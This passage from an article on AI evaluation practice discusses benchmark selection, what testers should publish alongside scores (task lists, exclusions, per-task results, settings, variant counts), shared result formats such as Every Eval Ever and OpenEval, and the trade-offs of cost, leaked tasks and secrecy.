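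Similar problems arise when choosing which whole benchmarks to run. On HELM Lite, a shortened version of HELM, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that new models' scores were harder to predict than those of randomly chosen models, whichever selection method it used. The chosen benchmarks also have to be ones that people run. In one test on Epoch AI's data, 65 new models had results on at least one of the five benchmarks that one method picked, compared with 12 for another method's picks. Predictions are much more accurate when more of a model's scores are known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress's median error for new models fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 2.6 with ten.

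### What to publish

Even a well-designed test is hard to compare with others if its report contains only a percentage. A complete report would include the following.

| Publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The task list, weights and scoring rules, fixed before the first run | Readers can see that nobody dropped tasks after seeing the results |
| Every attempt and every exclusion, with the reason | Readers can apply another scoring rule or calculate worst-case bounds |
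| The result on each task, including repeated attempts | Others can make paired comparisons and estimate difficulties |
| The model version, scaffold, tools, effort setting, limits and safeguards | Readers know which system earned the score |
| The number of variants tried and how the developer chose among them | Readers can allow for luck in the best score |

A tester who needs to keep the tasks private can publish a hash of the task list, a short code calculated from the file, before testing starts. Any later change to the file would produce a different hash, so an auditor with access to the list could confirm that it was written before the tests.

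Missing settings can cause large errors. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B. The difference came from the software that ran the test. The project offers a shared file format for recording who ran a test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means, with an optional file of results per task. Programs convert the output of three widely used testing tools, including Inspect, into this format. By May 2026, the project's public collection held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. The format requires few fields to make contributing easy, so a valid record can still lack much of the information needed for a comparison.

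*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing results per task should become the norm, because totals hide faults in the tests themselves. For example, 1,000 questions from bAbI are meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf fears. Based on the models' results, the questions fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answer: sheep, wolf, or mouse and cat. So some models may have scored well partly because they tended to name a particular animal. The paper also introduces OpenEval, an archive with over 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

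### Cost, leaked tasks and secrecy

If the tester has kept the model's answers, cost is a fairly weak objection to publishing them. Publishing doesn't require repeating the runs, which took more than 4,000 GPU hours for one model on HELM, according to Maia Polo and colleagues. Someone still has to convert and check the files, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive takes continuing work that no single team has much reason to fund.

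Leaked tasks are a more serious concern. The paper argues that developers can filter out test questions more easily if they know them, and that results per task help outsiders detect leaks. The first argument depends on developers wanting to filter. For tests that must stay secret, the paper's other suggestions are more convincing: holding back some tasks, giving access only to approved researchers, or publishing after a delay. A tester can also release each task's results under a code number, without its text. This is enough for paired comparisons and item response models, but outsiders can't then check whether a question is faulty.

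Developers may also want to protect their scaffolds and unreleased models, but they can complete much of the checklist without exposing either. A developer can state that it tried 27 variants without describing any of them, and a list of passes and failures reveals little about how a scaffold works. For anything more sensitive, an independent tester could inspect the full records in confidence and confirm that the published summary matches them. If the scaffold stays secret, readers can still compare the complete products, but they can't tell how much of one product's lead comes from its model.
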